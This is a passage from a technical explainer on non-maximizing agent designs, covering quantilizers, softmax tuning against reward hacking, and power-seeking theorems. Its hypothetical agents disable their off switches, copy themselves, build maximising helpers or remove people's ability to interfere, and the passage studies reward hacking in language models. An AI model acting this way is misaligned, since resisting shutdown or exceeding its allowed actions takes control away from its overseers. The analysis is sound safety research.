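Dividing by the standard deviation, as Khattar and colleagues did on their robot, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Khalaf and colleagues instead replace each score with its percentile, so the top-ranked action gets the same probability whether its score is 11 or 1,000. With a large pool of candidates, softmax on percentiles between 0 and 1 with β = 10 makes no action more than about 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the same limit as for a 0.1-quantilizer. But percentiles discard the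 size of each lead, so the agent treats a near-tie and a decisive advantage alike.

A designer can also choose the average score the task needs and solve for β. For the ten actions, an average of 8 requires β = 0.37 and an average of 6 requires β = 0.06. This method usually allows a smaller β than the ln(N)/β guarantee does, because that guarantee covers the worst case.

None of these methods gives the right β by itself, since that depends on the errors, as it did on Khattar and colleagues' robot.

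Heitzig and Potham leave β open for their agent that softly maximises human power, and the two risks they want β to balance can conflict sharply. In the earlier example, the agent has one good action at every step and one that would reduce people's power by ten bits. To keep the chance of ever taking the harmful action in 1,000 steps below 1%, β must be at least 1.66. But at that setting, overstating an action's power by three bits multiplies its odds of being chosen by 32, compared with 8 at β = 1.

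If a screen removes the actions the agent predicts to be harmful, the designer only has to consider mistaken predictions when setting β.

### Setting q

A smaller q raises both the average score and the limit on hidden harm, C/q, where C is the base distribution's expected hidden cost. If both are in the same units, the designer can choose the q that maximises

(average score of the top fraction q) − C/q.

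When scores are spread evenly over a range w, the average score of the top fraction falls by w/2 for each unit of q, and the best value is

q = √(2C/w),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A fourfold increase in C therefore doubles q.

This formula agrees with the ten-action example, in which w is effectively 10. The bad action is 20 points worse than its score and has a base probability of 10%, so C = 2. The formula gives q = 0.63, and the best number of actions was six out of ten. If the chance of the error is only 25%, then C = 0.5, the formula gives q = 0.32, and the best number was three.

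The formula is cautious because C/q is a worst case where all the hidden harm is among the top-scoring actions. If harm is spread evenly over the ranking, a small q does no more damage than a large one.

Estimating C is the hard part. A record without accidents does not show that C is zero. After n choices with no accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose operators made 3,000 choices without an accident, and an accident would be as bad as losing 1,000 points of score. The rate could then be 1 in 1,000, so C could be 1, which gives q = 0.45 when w is 10. If a task involves many choices, the limit has to cover the whole task.

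Copying the base distribution is sometimes the best option. Suppose most actions score 5, the rest score 9, and C = 0.1. If 10% of the base distribution scores 9, a 0.1-quantilizer has an average score of 9 and guarantees 9 − 1 = 8, while copying guarantees 5.4 − 0.1 = 5.3. If only 1% scores 9, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 9 − 10 = −1, while copying guarantees 4.9, and no value of q beats copying. Quantilizing is worthwhile when the base distribution fairly often produces actions that are much better than average.

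### Setting an aspiration level

The designer should set the aspiration level by asking how much the task needs and whether anyone would benefit from more. Basing it on what the agent could achieve is riskier, because that depends on the extreme scores, which are the least reliable. Suppose the designer sets the target 60% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, which is 6.4 for the ten actions. If an error raises the top score to 100, the target becomes 60.4, and the agent has to take that action at least 56% of the time to reach it. With a fixed target of 6, the agent never has to take it.

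The target should also be well below the top of the feasible range. Any target up to 9 lets the agent avoid the action scored 10. A target of 9.5 forces the agent to take that action at least half the time, and a target of 9.9 at least 90% of the time.

Screening can make a reasonable target infeasible. If only actions scored 7 to 10 pass, the agent can't average less than 7, so it can't meet a target of 6. Bringing home seven apples instead of six is harmless, so in that case the agent can aim for the nearest feasible value. With a drug, 7 units instead of 6 may be an overdose, and the agent should use its fallback.

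An interval usually describes the need better than a single number, and its width should match the error that people would tolerate. With an interval of 5 to 7, the agent could take any of the three actions scored in that range, or draw evenly from all ten, since their average is 5.5. But it could also take the action scored 10 up to 67% of the time and the action scored 1 otherwise, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing among the permitted mixtures, such as minimizing a safety loss. The top of the interval should be below the highest achievable value, because an interval of 5 to 10 would permit argmax.

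An aspiration-based agent needs scores on the right scale, so before setting a target of 6, a designer should check that actions with a predicted value of 6 deliver about 6 on average. Raising the target to compensate for inflated scores pushes the agent back towards the extreme scores that a target is meant to avoid. In the earlier bell-curve example, an agent that aimed for 8 got only 6.5, and it would have to aim for 11 to get 8.

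### Finding the best setting from examples

If the designer can measure the true value of some actions, they can replace much of this guesswork with data. Khalaf and colleagues, working on language models, developed a method for this. They call the score the *proxy reward* and the true value the *true reward*. The *hacking threshold* is the setting beyond which sharper selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising.

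In one of their examples, the true reward of an answer at percentile u of the proxy reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. Best-of-N averages 0.19 with one sample, reaches its maximum of 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 with 100, so the hacking threshold is about 12 samples. A quantilizer at its best setting, q ≈ 0.14, averages 0.80 because it covers the region around the peak without concentrating its choices at the very top.

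Searching for the threshold is easy if there is only one peak, as Khalaf and colleagues' theorem about a single change of direction implies. The theorem covers one-parameter rules in which raising the parameter always shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones. Khalaf and colleagues call a decline followed by an improvement *reward grokking*.

The theorem as stated covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose actions score 0, 1, 2 or 3, with base probabilities in the ratio 1 to 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average true reward under softmax is 0.09 at β = 0, rises to 0.83 at β = 4.6, falls to 0.17 at β = 9.2 and rises again to 0.91 at β = 13.8. The theorem holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is a natural assumption when scores are reliable up to some level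 and misleading above it, but a designer should test a range of values of β before trusting the first peak.

The peak can also lie outside the usable range. In the ten-action example it is at a negative β, and for best-of-N it could be at fewer than one sample. In such cases, the best usable setting is the one that ignores the scores.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-N gives only coarse control because N has to be a whole number. Going from one sample to two raises the average percentile from 50 to 67. Soft best-of-N allows finer adjustments but has two parameters, N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose *best-of-Poisson*, which has only one, μ. The agent draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

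The average number of samples is μ + 1, which the designer can adjust continuously by changing μ. With μ = 9, the agent takes 10 samples on average, and its chosen answer averages the 90.1st percentile, compared with 90.9 for best-of-10. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model, so designers can set μ from the screen's error rate the same way they set N.

Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to softmax with a base distribution when the scores are percentiles. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher. Sampling exactly from this softmax is impractical, so Best-of-Poisson can serve as a substitute that takes little compute. It can't replace softmax on raw scores, which can give an outlier far more probability.

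### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, *HedgeTune*, works in three steps:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both their proxy rewards and their true rewards.
2. Replace the proxy rewards with percentiles.
3. Use a standard root-finding method to find the setting at which a small increase in sharpness no longer changes the expected true reward.

For soft best-of-N, the third step looks for the β at which the average covariance between percentile and true reward is zero. For best-of-N, if r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, it solves

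∫ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

and rounds N to a whole number. The calibration happens once, in advance, and needs no access to the inner workings of either model.

HedgeTune found the correct threshold for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson in the example with a peak at the 92nd percentile. Soft best-of-N is harder to tune because the theorem doesn't cover it and the researchers report that the standard calculation was numerically unstable. If N is too small for any β to reach the threshold, HedgeTune returns the best β available.

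In the first experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and introduced errors by reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for the highest-ranked ones, leaving the other scores correct. They measured how often the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong, soft best-of-N with a tuned β did about 10% better than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples.

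The second experiment used errors that arose in training. It covered 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true rewards, and much smaller models trained to imitate its judgements supplied the proxy rewards. Each small model learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers, and in some cases a quarter of the labels were wrong.

True reward often rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, especially with noisy labels or little training data. With a suitable β, soft best-of-N reached the peak and then stayed nearly level. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best setting was β = 0. In a few runs, true reward stayed flat or fell at first and rose only with many samples, so a designer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement.

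In a later presentation, Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning also reduced reward hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. These questions have known answers, so the true reward is easy to obtain.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the approach to a weighted ensemble of language models and reward models. It tunes the weights on a small set of verified answers so that unreliable models count for less. The tuned ensemble kept improving as the number of samples grew and outperformed best-of-N with various reward models. The correlation between the models' errors is important, because models that make the same mistakes can't correct one another.

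### The need for true values

HedgeTune needs true rewards for a representative sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. Errors in those rewards then affect the tuned setting.

For a screened agent, the sample should consist of actions that passed the screen, because the screen changes which errors remain. It also has to be large enough to contain those errors. If one in 10,000 actions that pass the screen is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the tuned setting will be too sharp. A worst-case limit such as 1/q still holds for errors the sample missed, so a designer could choose a setting from data and cap it with a worst-case limit.

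True values are also harder to get for actions than for exam answers. An agent can't safely try a dangerous movement to label it, so the labels have to come from human reviewers or from a simulator more accurate than the one the agent uses for its scores. A designer can tune the rule offline with an accurate simulator that is too slow for the robot to run at every step.

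## Whether softer choice stops an agent from seeking power

A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) counts against the idea that an agent has less use for power if it doesn't maximise. The theorem covers softmax choice, quantilizing and satisficing as well as argmax. Power here includes money, computers and control of the agent's own off switch. An agent with more power can do more of almost anything, and it may gain that power at people's expense.

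### Counting outcomes

Suppose a household robot can end the day in three ways. It can let its owner shut it down, or it can disable the off switch and then either clean the kitchen or patrol the garden. Turner and Tadepalli would count disabling the switch as seeking power, because it lets the robot do well at a wider range of goals.

A goal gives each outcome a value. If the values are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals, and shutdown is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two. The table gives the chance that the robot disables the switch.

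| Rule | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 | Average over all six goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 49% | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5, even base | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Even draw from outcomes worth 3 or more | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Target of 5, met by the outcome worth 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

Every rule gives the same average because each depends only on the outcomes' values. Across all six goals, each of the three outcomes is therefore chosen equally often, and two of them require disabling the switch. If a hundred outcomes required disabling it and only one was shutdown, the average would be 99%.

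Softer choice changes only which goals lead an agent to seek power. Argmax always disables the off switch when shutdown is the second-best outcome and always accepts shutdown when it is the best. An even draw from the satisfactory outcomes disables the switch half the time in both cases. Softening the choice can therefore make an agent with a well-chosen goal more dangerous.

### Retargetable rules

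A decision rule is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to another set B if some fixed swap in the goal makes B more likely than A whenever the original goal made A more likely than B. In the example, A is shutdown, B contains the other two outcomes, and one such swap exchanges the values of shutdown and cleaning. An agent is not retargetable if it accepts shutdown regardless of its goal.

Exchanging the values of shutdown and patrolling works too. In general, suppose that n swaps each turn every goal that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same goal twice. Then among all the ways to rearrange a goal's values, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. As a result, the more power is at stake, the larger the share of goals that lead an agent to seek it, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes.

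Turner and Tadepalli show that this holds for softmax, satisficing, quantilizing and taking the best of k randomly drawn options, and even for an agent that minimises its score.

### What the theorem assumes

The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling outcomes can turn the smaller set into n separate parts of the larger. Having more options is not enough. Suppose that disabling the switch leads only to two gambles, one with a 70% chance of cleaning and a 30% chance of patrolling, and the other with the chances reversed. Each goal assigns the values 10, 9 and 0 to cleaning, patrolling and shutdown in some order. When shutdown is worth 9, the better gamble is worth only 7. Argmax therefore chooses shutdown whenever it is worth 9 or 10, as it is under four of the six goals, even though two options keep power and only one gives it up.

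The rule must also depend only on the options' expected values. For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli assume a uniform base distribution, which makes every option equally likely before the agent ranks them. A base distribution that imitates people doesn't meet this condition. With such a base, a 0.1-quantilizer disables the switch at most ten times as often as a human would, even if its goal gives shutdown no value.

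This protection weakens if ordinary human plans rarely complete the task. Suppose one human plan in 100 completes it, and one in ten of those disables the switch. Disabling the switch then has a base probability of 0.1%. But if a designer sets q to 0.01 to get the task done, the agent could disable the switch up to 10% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses among outcomes and can bring them about. Random key presses in *Pac-Man* soon get the character killed, but an agent that picks a final outcome at random and steers towards it usually has to keep the character alive to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. The theorem is therefore less relevant to a robot that scores two-second movements by immediate progress than to an agent that scores them by long-term results.

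An agent's skill also affects whether changing its reward can redirect it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, one learning algorithm from 2015 never leaves the first room under any of the rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so switching between those rewards can't send it to other rooms. They speculate that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable, which would make power-seeking more common as agents improve.

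### Whether the count predicts anything

The theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, but designers don't choose goals that way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier version of the theorem, which covered only optimal agents. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of these values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one.

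Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With ten such states in the robot example, at least five times as many goals would favour Dreamland as would favour disabling the switch. If agents behaved this way, designers could easily remove the danger. But counting states is a poor guide to a capable agent's behaviour if the agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same.

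This is a strong objection to reading "most goals" as "most agents that people will build", and Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build such agents. But the theorem does show that softness alone is not a safeguard against power-seeking. Any safety has to come from the goal, the base distribution, the screen or some other part of the design that treats power differently from other outcomes.

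### Heitzig's reply

Heitzig (2024) discusses the theorem with readers of *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts about the SatisfIA project. Heitzig accepts that the theorem applies to satisficers and quantilizers, but doubts Turner's broader claim that no scheme based on expected utility can escape it. To Heitzig, the counting argument seems to assume that the agent still chooses evenly at random among some set of plans, whereas SatisfIA's agents use explicit safety criteria to select among the plans that meet their target.

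The first half of this reply fails because the published theorem covers any rule that depends only on expected utilities, random or not. In the table above, the robot with a target of 5 never randomises, and on average it disables the switch as often as the others.

The second half does succeed, because a safety loss stays attached to an outcome when the goal's values are swapped, so the swap no longer redirects the agent in the same way. Suppose the robot takes the outcome with the lowest safety loss among those worth 3 or more, and shutdown has the lowest loss. It then accepts shutdown when shutdown is worth 10 or 5, and disables the switch only when shutdown is worth 0. Averaged over the goals, the robot's chance of disabling the switch falls from 67% to 33%. The remaining 33% comes from goals that the robot can't satisfy without disabling the switch.

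Heitzig concedes that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may be too common for a random draw to avoid, and gives this as the reason for using safety criteria. This weakens the argument by Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, that a random draw from the adequate actions is itself a safety measure.

The same problem can return if the agent applies its safety criteria softly, because many unlikely plans can together outweigh a likely one, as they can under softmax. If one adequate plan has a safety loss of 0 and 1,000 others have a loss of 1, β must be at least 11.5 to keep the chance of an unsafe plan below 1%. A designer who sets β without knowing how many unsafe plans exist could choose a value far from the one needed.

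The criteria must also detect power reliably. Heitzig wants some of them to measure how much power the agent has at each step, and mentions several existing candidates. One is Turner's *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner found that it produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds even when those other goals were random. Heitzig says that computing such measures in complex environments is a key challenge.

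### Whether a screen for human power helps

A screen can remove options before the choice rule is applied. Suppose an agent can reach 10 outcomes that leave people's power intact, and 1,000 more only by taking power from people. Without a screen, any rule that depends only on the outcomes' values picks one of the 1,000 about 99% of the time, averaged over all the ways to rearrange those values among the outcomes. A perfect screen lowers this to zero for every goal, because it leaves none of the 1,000 to pick.

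An imperfect screen leaves a smaller version of the same problem:

| Share of power-taking outcomes that the screen misses | Number missed | Average chance that the agent takes power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9% |

A screen that catches 99% of the dangerous outcomes still leaves the agent as likely to take power as not. The effect depends on how many dangerous outcomes the screen misses relative to the number of safe ones. If it misses 100, the theorem still applies, and at least ten times as many goals favour taking power as favour leaving it alone. If it misses one, the safe outcomes contain ten copies of that outcome, so the theorem applies in the opposite direction, towards safety.

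These figures assume that the screen's misses are unrelated to the agent's goal. If the same error corrupts both the screen and the scores, argmax may choose an outcome the screen missed more often than the table shows. In that case, softer choice can help.

The theorem is about the agent's own options, while a screen for human power checks whether people lose power. Some ways of gaining options, such as charging a battery, take nothing from anyone, and the screen rightly passes them. Others are dangerous only because of what the agent might do later. An agent that copies itself to a second computer and expects to keep behaving well may predict no loss of human power. A separate limit on the agent's power, such as SatisfIA's disordering potential, could catch this case.

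A screen can also miss small losses of power. Suppose a person can attain any of 1,000 goals, one of which is having the robot off. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, disabling the switch lowers that person's immediate power from log₂ 1,000 to log₂ 999, a loss of 0.0014 bits. A screen that ignores losses below 0.01 bits, to allow for errors in the agent's model, would pass the action unless the model also predicted later harm. Small losses can also add up. If each action may remove 0.001 bits compared with the situation just before it, 10,000 actions can remove 10 bits, which is all the power this person has. Measuring every loss from a fixed starting value prevents this.

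### Building or hiring a maximiser

Even if an agent doesn't maximise, it may create something that does. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent that can modify itself can easily reach a satisfactory expected result by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected result is at least as good as a satisficer's, and rewriting some code may be simpler than devising a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their design reliably prevents them from becoming maximisers. Readers of the essay add that a satisficer could build a separate maximising helper, which might carry on after its maker was satisfied.

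One reader's example shows when a satisficer would have to become a maximiser. A contestant on a game show needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If the contestant loses a coin toss, the prize is 8. If the contestant wins, the host offers 9, but refusing the offer raises the prize to 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, which meets its target, so its expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse, so its expected prize is 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

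Other readers reply that an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance can plan to refuse the 9. It then doesn't need to rewrite itself, but it still acts as a maximiser would, because 9 is the highest expected prize available. The ordinary satisficer would already meet a target of 8.5, so the pressure to maximise comes from setting the target at the top of the feasible range, which a designer can avoid.

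An agent with a lower target doesn't need to build a maximiser, but it still might, since a satisficer has no reason to prefer other adequate plans. An agent that aims for an exact average could also build one. For example, if a maximising helper would achieve 10 and the worst action achieves 1, an agent with a target of 6 could build the helper with probability 5/9 and take the worst action otherwise.

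Taylor replies that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. In MIRI's summary, a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if delegation is bizarre under its base distribution, even if the maximiser would score higher. The 1/q limit applies to delegation as it does to any other action.

The reply holds only if delegation is rare. If the base distribution is drawn from an engineer who starts other AI agents every day, delegation is common in it, and a quantilizer could delegate every time if that scored best. Even rare delegation can do lasting damage, because a single maximiser may keep acting long after the agent chose to create it. A screen could reject delegation, but only if it could recognise a maximiser in unfamiliar code or predict what the new agent will do.

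### Modest goals that conflict with people's

A reader of Heitzig's series objects that the real problem is conflict between goals, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with humanity. People who learned of its goal would shut it down, so the surest way to make the paperclips might be to remove people's ability to interfere. On this view, quantilizing is a dead end, because an agent can pursue a goal much too far without pursuing it to its logical extreme.

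Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem and describes aspirations as potentially necessary for safety, but not a complete plan. In Heitzig's view, an agent's goals come from the tasks people give it, so these conflicts are ultimately between people. The agent should refuse a task that would probably interfere with other people's foreseeable goals, as making a trillion paperclips would. For the most powerful systems, some form of human jury might have to approve each plan. Heitzig expects such a system to reject almost any goal of maximising something. Aspiration levels still don't solve the problem of building an agent that recognises these conflicts.

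The certainty the designer demands also matters. Suppose that in 5% of runs people shut an agent down before it finishes, and that it succeeds in all the others. An agent that needs a 90% chance of making ten paperclips can leave the off switch alone, but one that needs a 99% chance can't, even though the goal is still only ten paperclips. If a screen stops the agent from disabling the switch, its chance of success can't exceed 95%, and the designer has to lower the required chance to that level or below.
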